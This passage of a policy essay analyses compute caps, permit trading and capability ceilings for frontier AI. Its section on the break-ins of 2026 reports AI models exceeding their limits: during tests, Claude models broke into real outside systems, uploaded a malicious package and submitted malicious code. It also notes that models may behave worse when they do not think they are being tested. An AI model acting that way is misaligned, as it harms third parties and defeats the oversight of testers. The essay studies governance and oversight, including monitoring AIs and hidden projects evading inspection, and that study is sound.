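The formula can also be used to estimate how the ten-firm trade, in which the buyer quadruples its compute and six sellers halve theirs, affects timing. With a threefold yearly gain, the buyer would reach any given ability about 15 months earlier than without the trade, and each seller would reach it nearly 8 months later. Dangerous abilities would therefore appear sooner but spread more slowly. The slowdown is probably smaller than the formula implies, because followers can copy the leaders.

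### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models give the best evidence on how fast abilities spread, because their release dates show when an ability became available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as well on a broad index of abilities. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

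The lag depends on when you measure it. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, but the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may also have had equally good private models earlier, so the lag could be longer if counted from when an ability first existed.

The lag in hacking ability matters more here than the lag on a broad index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures it with a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

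AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives similar figures for two earlier models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The simulation is weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of that kind.

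*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a bigger gap between open and closed models on tests whose questions are private. This suggests that public benchmarks overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because some of the questions end up in the models' training data.

| Source | What the tests cover | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Broad index | 3 months |
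| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Broad index | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A single benchmark can be misleading. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security holes, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the broader cyber index puts it half a year behind.

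The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps it has seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

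Even the longer lags are shorter than the differences in compute would suggest. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If Chinese laboratories trained on a seventh of the compute their American rivals used, the formula would put them almost two years behind. National totals are a poor guide to the size of any one run, but Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, also reports that Moonshot, which develops Kimi, competes with the leaders on far fewer resources. Distillation and published research probably explain part of why the lags are so short. Cutting followers' compute may therefore slow them less than a regulator would hope.

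Someone who downloads a model needs only enough compute to run it, and that amount is also falling. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### How fast the price of an ability falls

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of a fixed benchmark result falls about 73-fold a year, with a wide spread around that figure. Most other estimates are lower. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

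The price of a given ability can fall much faster in a single example than on average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could get the same score for $0.0004 a question. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI study found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

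*The Price of Progress* (2025) found slower price declines of about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 12-fold on competition mathematics and 5-fold on a software-engineering test. The 90% confidence interval for the software test runs from a small price increase to a 32-fold fall.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in prices, using an index that covers the whole market and adjusts list prices for the quality of the models on sale. By this measure, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, though he had token counts from only one point in time.

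For misuse, the lowest cost of reaching a given ability is the better measure, because an attacker can choose the cheapest model that works. This cost can fall much faster than the median cost of a correct answer. In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, the cost of reaching a given score fell sharply, but on questions that both older and newer models could answer, the median cost of a fully correct answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents.

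The cheapest model may be closed, in which case its developer can watch for misuse and ban the user. For open-weight models alone, *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given score fell a little under 5-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics. This is probably the most relevant figure for people who worry about unsupervised use, though it is uncertain by a factor of about two either way.

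Falling costs weaken a cap on total compute as well. Suppose the cap holds the number of chips fixed and the compute needed for a task falls fivefold a year. After two years, the same chips can do the task 25 times as often. (Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips or lower profit margins, which don't have this effect.)

Total compute also doesn't determine how many people can use an ability at least once. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Thousands of people could afford one such attack under any plausible compute cap.

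### Why the number of holders may matter

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing the design of a pathogen. If the members judge the action separately, the one with the most optimistic estimate of its value decides for all of them. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will mistake a harmful action for a worthwhile one, even if everyone means well.

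For example, suppose that releasing a model would do harm, and that each laboratory estimates the net effect with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is half the size of the true harm. A single laboratory would wrongly expect a benefit about 2% of the time. Among fifty laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is about 68%. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer more to the group's judgment.

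The same arithmetic applies to carelessness and malice. If each holder of a dangerous ability again has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, as in the ten-firm example, fifty independent holders give a risk of

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

Real holders don't fail independently. If all fifty run the same model with the same flaw, they may all fail together or not at all, and the chance that at least one fails could be much closer to 1%. Holders also differ in how dangerous they are. The fifty-first might be a hospital or a terrorist, so the number of holders above a danger level is only a rough guide to risk.

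In this example, a longer lag helps, but the benefit is limited. Keeping the ability away from the fifty holders for an extra three months avoids about a 12% chance of catastrophe, as long as the original holder doesn't cause one in the meantime. The benefit is larger if defenders use the time to make the ability less dangerous.

### What defenders can do with a head start

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix security holes before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. The performance effect helps defenders who work with a leading laboratory, because they have better models than the attackers when the older ability spreads.

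The repair effort is already large. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert thinks more people and money are now going into patching the internet, and he takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working.

Finding a security hole first doesn't always protect people, though. In the Firefox test, the model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker could learn from each fix where to look. A defender with a better model can therefore help an attacker with a worse one, unless the update reaches users quickly.

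Safeguards on open models do little to delay the spread of frontier abilities. AISI reports that these safeguards hardly hindered its tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning actors.

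A head start helps defenders less in biology. Browser makers can send an update to hundreds of millions of computers in days, but vaccines and better ventilation take far longer. If defenders need two years and the ability spreads six months after it first appears, they will still be unprepared, and delaying that first appearance would be safer.

### When one holder has too much power

The opposite worry is that a single holder could use AI to dominate everyone else. Having several developers gives people alternatives and makes it harder for a company or government to use a decisive advantage before others can respond.

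The risk of a seizure of power falls as the number of holders grows, at least at first, while the risk of misuse rises. Suppose each holder adds a 1% yearly risk of misuse. Going from one holder to five then raises the total risk of misuse from 1% to about 5%, which would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of a seizure of power by more than four percentage points. Going from five to fifty adds another 35 points, and the extra holders probably do much less to keep the others in check. With these made-up numbers, a few holders would be better than either one or fifty. But they would have to be real rivals, because five companies controlled by one government might check each other very little.

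A small firm that downloads an open-weight model equal to the leader's may be able to run a few hundred copies while the leader runs millions. Whoever buys most of the world's compute allowances could therefore gain a great deal of power even if everyone had the same models. That is a reason to limit how many allowances one owner can hold, whether or not the owner uses them for a large training run.

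### The break-ins of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The same model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a separate test by AISI in July, though AISI says no harm resulted.

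These cases fit the largest-run view fairly well. Each involved a single deployment of a frontier model, so the break-ins required ability but not millions of copies. A cap on total compute would almost certainly have made no difference, because even a long test uses very little compute. But ability was not the only cause, since newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI repeated its scenario. Those models also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they think the situation is real.

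Five cases are weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample of serious AI incidents, the absence of mass deployment among them would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with its involvement in up to 45% of all such incidents. The sample is also far from random, because four of the cases come from one company and share a cause, and all five come from tests designed to find out how well frontier models can hack. None came close to a catastrophe, and the most damaging incidents may have quite different causes.

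However, Axios reports that researchers at Dream, a cybersecurity company, found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Attacks like this are easier to miss than a failed test at a leading laboratory, so the share of incidents that require a frontier model may be smaller than the published cases suggest.

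## Three proposals for tradable compute, tested against both views

Three schemes published in 2026 would let companies trade compute, or permission to own it, under a cap. They have different aims, and only one also limits how capable a single model may become.

| | Christoph | *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Plan A in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap covers | All compute for high-stakes training runs in a given period | Operations used to run models, but not to train them | Growth in the number of chips and robots |
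| Who trades | Developers of the most powerful models | Companies that deploy AI | Companies that want chips or robots |
| Main aim | Make safety work pay | Save energy and help small firms and academics | Delay superintelligence until 2040 |
| Separate limit on one model | None | None | A capability ceiling |

A simple test for each scheme is to suppose that a leading laboratory buys every permit it can.

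### Cheaper permits for safer developers

Joel Christoph proposed his scheme in an article for the World Economic Forum in February 2026. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and cap the compute available for all of them together. Independent evaluations would then help to set a risk multiplier for each developer:

permits needed = compute of the run × risk multiplier.

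Suppose three developers each hold permits for 10^26 FLOP. The one with a multiplier of 1 can do a run of that size. The one with good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 can do a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the one with poor safeguards and a multiplier of 2 can do a run of only 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Christoph wants this result because it gives companies a financial reason to spend more on security and testing.

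He draws on both views of risk. He singles out big training runs, as the largest-run view does, but adds up their compute, so ten runs of 10^26 FLOP count the same as one of 10^27.

Now suppose ten developers hold permits for 10^26 FLOP each. Nine have a multiplier of 1, and the leading laboratory has a multiplier of 0.5. If the laboratory buys all the other developers' permits, its largest run grows tenfold, from 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A sale usually leaves total compute unchanged, but here the total rises by about 80%, from 1.1 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, because each permit allows the laboratory twice as much compute as it allowed the seller.

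This would be fine if risk grew in proportion to compute and the multiplier measured each developer's safety correctly, because each permit would then carry the same risk whoever used it. But suppose risk grows with the square of a run's size, and the laboratory really is half as dangerous as other firms at any given size. With the same permits as an average firm, it can do a run twice as large, which carries ½ × 2² = 2 times the risk of that firm's run, even though the safety discount is accurate. To keep the risk equal, the regulator should let the laboratory do a run only about 1.4 times as large.

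A regulator could instead require more permits per operation for larger runs. If the number of permits equaled the square of the run's size, ten firms doing runs of 10 units would need 100 permits each. A firm that bought all 1,000 could then do a run of about 32 units, instead of the 100 it could do if every unit needed one permit. Companies would have a strong reason to cheat, though, because a run of 10 units disguised as two runs of 5 would need only half the permits.

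Christoph acknowledges that split workloads are already a problem in the simpler scheme. A developer who breaks a large run into pieces below the high-stakes threshold needs no permits. Counting all the training that went into a model and its predecessors would help, but the regulator would have to know that the pieces belonged together. Christoph also worries about how to define a high-stakes run, and about governments using the monitoring to spy on private innovation.

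His enforcement plan relies on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion, without policing every run as it happens. This makes sense for pollution, where a missed violation adds only a little to the total harm. On the largest-run view, however, a single missed run could cause a catastrophe.

The history of carbon trading raises a similar difficulty. The European Union issued too many permits after it launched its market in 2005, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that emissions covered by the market have fallen by about 47%. Europe could make up for some of its early mistakes by emitting less later, but a regulator who issued too many compute permits at first couldn't undo the training runs companies had done with them.

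The multiplier is also hard to set. Evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to judge a developer by its earlier models and its security. Their verdict would be worth a lot of money, since halving a laboratory's multiplier has the same effect as doubling its permits. Christoph points out that bank regulators face similar problems of measurement and gaming when they set capital requirements according to risk, and he thinks imperfect pricing is still better than none. That may be true on average, but one developer whose multiplier is set too low might still be able to do a run large enough to endanger everyone.

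### Permits for running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi aim to cut the energy that AI uses and help academics and smaller companies compete, rather than to reduce AI risk. They estimate that answering OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day takes around 10^27 FLOP a year, comparable to the largest training runs, and requires at least 120,000 H100s costing $3.6 billion. OpenAI probably uses several times that many H100s. Under their scheme, a company that answered prompts efficiently could sell the allowances it didn't need.

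Bornstein and Bedi describe two common ways of giving allowances away. In grandfathering, a company receives a fixed fraction of what it used in the past. A laboratory that used 100 units might get 90, and a start-up with no history would get nothing, which would be an odd way to help small firms. Benchmarking is more common in existing carbon markets:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

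For AI, output might be the number of questions answered, and the benchmark might be the amount of compute allowed per question. The assistance factor lets the regulator give a particular company a larger or smaller allowance, for example to reward it for using clean energy. Some carbon markets set the benchmark at 90% of the industry average.

Suppose two companies each answer 100 million questions. The efficient one uses 50 units of compute and the other uses 150, so the average is 100, and each company gets an allowance of 90. The efficient company can sell 40 units. The other is 60 short, so even if it buys all 40, it must cut its use by 20.

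If both companies answer twice as many questions the next year, this formula gives them twice the allowances. Benchmarking on its own therefore limits the compute used for each answer but lets the total grow. To cap total compute, the regulator would also have to scale everyone's allowances down to a fixed sum. If the regulator measures output in tokens, a company whose model reasons for ten times as long gets ten times the allowances, whereas if it counts answers, long reasoning becomes expensive because it brings no extra allowances.

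If a leading laboratory buys all the inference allowances, it can run more copies of its models, but it can't do a bigger training run than before, because training never required allowances. On the largest-run view, the purchase itself hardly matters. It doesn't change total compute either, but it does change who runs the copies. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a few companies could reach human-level AI with nobody able to check their power. Free trade in allowances could make this worse, because small firms that sold theirs would earn money but would have to stop serving customers.

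A price on inference could also push some compute into training. Take Ord's rule that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training, and suppose a laboratory wants to answer the same questions equally well at the lowest cost. Its best choice is then to spend 0.7 times as much on inference as on training. If allowances double the cost of inference, the laboratory should increase training compute by a factor of

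2^(0.7/1.7) ≈ 1.33

and cut inference by about a third. That isn't a dramatic change. The largest runs grew by about that much every two and a half months between 2010 and 2023. There is also an effect in the other direction, because laboratories pay for training by selling access to models, and a tax on using the models makes a new one less profitable.

The exemption for training could matter more than the price, because a laboratory could classify any inference that produces training data as "training" and use unlimited compute for it.

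The scheme would also reward companies for inventing more efficient AI. Bornstein and Bedi see DeepSeek as an encouraging example, since US export controls on chips gave it a reason to develop designs that need less compute. But many of these improvements also reduce the compute needed for training. For someone worried about catastrophe, rewarding companies for getting more from each operation while leaving training unrestricted is a strange policy. Neither researcher offers the scheme as protection against catastrophe, though, so it would be unfair to judge it a failure for not providing any.

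### Plan A's permits and capability ceiling

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The countries in the deal later restrict AI-run industry to special zones where they can monitor one another, and cap the growth of compute and robots at fourfold a year. In 2032, the United States is allowed 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. Companies want more, so the price of a permit for one robot rises to about $200,000, which would make permits for all 80 million worth $16 trillion.

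Rodriguez and Cox instead describe a limit of one doubling a year, but the two figures probably refer to different things. The scenario caps the machines at fourfold growth, while the doubling in Rodriguez and Cox's summary limits economic growth, which they put at about 85% a year in 2032–33.

Governments would use the proceeds from selling permits to pay every citizen a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* explains why the permits could be valuable. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect that if AI can do all essential work, most income will go to whoever owns the chips and robots, because these will become the scarcest things in the economy. Selling permits would give the public some of that income.

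The dividend also gives the public a reason to want more chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) ties the dividend to compute, with payments rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A politician who wanted to slow the growth of compute would have to explain to voters why their payments would be smaller than they expected.

Plan A addresses the largest-run objection with a capability ceiling, which is separate from the permit market. Companies may train models only in monitored data centres and only up to the ceiling, so a laboratory would have to stop there even if it bought every compute permit in the world. The United States and China raise the ceiling together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

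A limit on capability remains effective when algorithms improve, unlike a limit in FLOP. But inspectors would have to test the model during training to know when it had reached the limit, and then governments would have to agree on what the results meant.

That would be hard without the decision procedures that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* found missing from the plan. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how it might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use, and academics start to suspect that the model has also become smarter. An overstretched American agency takes weeks to raise the matter, and by then European and American companies have copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic fight because nothing terrible has happened yet. The commenter would trust governments more to control chips and factories, because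 those are physical objects.

Inspectors could also miss some chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project (AIFP) expects them to find about 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025 would be about 240,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the low efficiency of Beam's pre-training, these could complete a run of about 10^27 FLOP in a year. AIFP calculates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but no ceiling on compute or capability would constrain it in the meantime.

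Consumer electronics could also offer a way around the controls. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a fallback in case production of consumer chips heads towards twice its current level. Governments might then cap these chips and make the permits tradable, or have manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI. A permit market could help inspectors in this case, because a record of sales would show whether someone was quietly accumulating chips.

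### The chips that remain under Plan A

The capability ceiling does little to limit the total amount of compute in the world. At the efficiency of Beam's pre-training, the 5 billion H100-equivalents that the United States may have in 2032 could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than three minutes. They could also run about 5 billion copies, more than half the number of people alive today, of the fairly demanding human-level AI that Karnofsky imagined.

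Plan A also stops at roughly the level where Karnofsky's argument is strongest. In the scenario Rodriguez and Cox describe, the AI population doubles once or twice a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. If one company owned most of the permits, it could employ most of the country's workforce in the form of AI, even if its models were no better than anyone else's.

AIFP relies mainly on controlling these systems. In the scenario, they work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. This could work well while the deal lasts. If the deal broke down, the chips would still be there, and Davidson's criticism about a faster runaway would apply.

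AIFP has reasons for accepting so much compute. Astral Codex Ten argues that going too slowly is also dangerous, because international agreements don't last forever. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The longer governments wait, the more time a hidden project has to catch up, and the less hardware anyone needs to build a dangerous model. Plan A therefore uses many human-level AIs to work on alignment before the agreement can collapse. The argument depends on those AIs doing useful, honest work, and it offers little reason to let one company buy most of them.

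### A ceiling that money cannot raise

The three schemes suggest a rule for anyone who takes the largest-run view seriously. Trade in total compute is tolerable only if a separate limit stops a developer from turning all its permits into one dangerous model. In Christoph's scheme, adding a per-run ceiling would give

largest permitted run = the smaller of the ceiling and (permits held ÷ risk multiplier).

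A developer can buy more permits, and a good safety rating can lower its multiplier, but neither should raise the ceiling. A safer developer could still get its permits more cheaply. Whether to allow it a larger run should be a separate decision by the regulator, based on evidence about that run.

The ceiling has to apply to every training run, including those on chips a laboratory already has. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects that even if total compute grows more slowly, laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total.

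A ceiling on run size reduces the gains from trade, because some of those gains come from doing one large run. Suppose a laboratory has 10 units of compute and can buy another 30. The 40 units would be worth $8 billion to it in one run, or $6 billion in four runs of 10. The laboratory's original units are worth $1.5 billion in their current use, and the other 30 are worth $3 billion to their sellers. Without a ceiling, trade creates a gain of $3.5 billion. A ceiling of 10 units per run lowers the gain by $2 billion to $1.5 billion, so trade is still worthwhile.

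A ceiling would delay medicines and other discoveries because nobody would be allowed to train the models that would have found them. If the danger starts well above the ceiling, people would lose those benefits without becoming safer. A ceiling in FLOP would also have to keep falling as algorithms improve, so it would gradually restrict far more companies. A capability ceiling avoids this problem, but capability is harder to measure than FLOP.

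On the total-compute view, even a perfect per-run ceiling leaves most of the risk. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A laboratory with that many could do about 70 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year at the efficiency of Beam's pre-training. It could use those runs as experiments to find better algorithms, or use the compute to run millions of copies of an existing model. Buying more permits would let it do more of both.

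A cap on the total restricts how much of this happens worldwide, while a limit on the share of permits one owner can hold would restrict how much happens in one place. The ownership limit would matter most to people who worry about a runaway inside one company or a seizure of power. It would have to count rented chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. It would also prevent a careful laboratory from buying out careless rivals, so it could do harm if the regulator knew which laboratories were careful.

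A total cap and a per-run ceiling therefore work better together than either does alone. The ceiling makes it safer to let companies trade under the cap, and the cap limits what they can do with the models that the ceiling allows. But someone who thinks the world already has too many chips should want a lower cap, since no trading rule would reduce that number.

### Reasons to have no market

Regulators could instead give each company a fixed quota that it can't sell. A company could then enlarge its largest run only by rearranging its own compute or waiting longer. Some chips would go to companies that got little value from them, and new companies would depend on the regulator for a quota. This might still be the better policy if regulators could enforce a limit on holdings but couldn't reliably tell where one training run ended and another began.

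Other people don't want compute to be available for frontier AI at all. The scenario's alternative, Plan S, would shut down AI development almost completely. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI considers Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. Soares expects people and AIs working together on alignment to reach wrong answers, and thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back off. He gives Plan A some credit because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to switch to Plan S.

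A permit market could make that switch harder, because by then companies would have paid enormous sums for permits and citizens would be living on the proceeds. AIFP sees the payments as an advantage, because people who benefit from a deal have a reason to keep it. Both arguments seem right, since the dividend would help protect the agreement from people who want to stop as well as from those who want to go faster.

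A commenter in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes "Plan A*", which falls between the two plans. Algorithms would continue to improve, but governments would slow progress by heavily restricting the supply of chips. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The plan could include trade under a very low cap, but if risk grows with the largest run, it would still need a ceiling on each run.

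Another commenter goes much further and proposes destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again might take 10 to 20 years. This would address the worry about chip stocks far better than any permit scheme, but the stock market would crash and governments would have to compensate the owners.

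AIFP replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project would matter more, as it would under Davidson's hardware freeze. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips, only about 0.002% of the American cap in 2032, might then be the most powerful in the world. The commenter was less worried, because chips tend to break after about five years and spies would probably find the project. Governments that had just destroyed their own chip industries would presumably also be willing to bomb someone else's.
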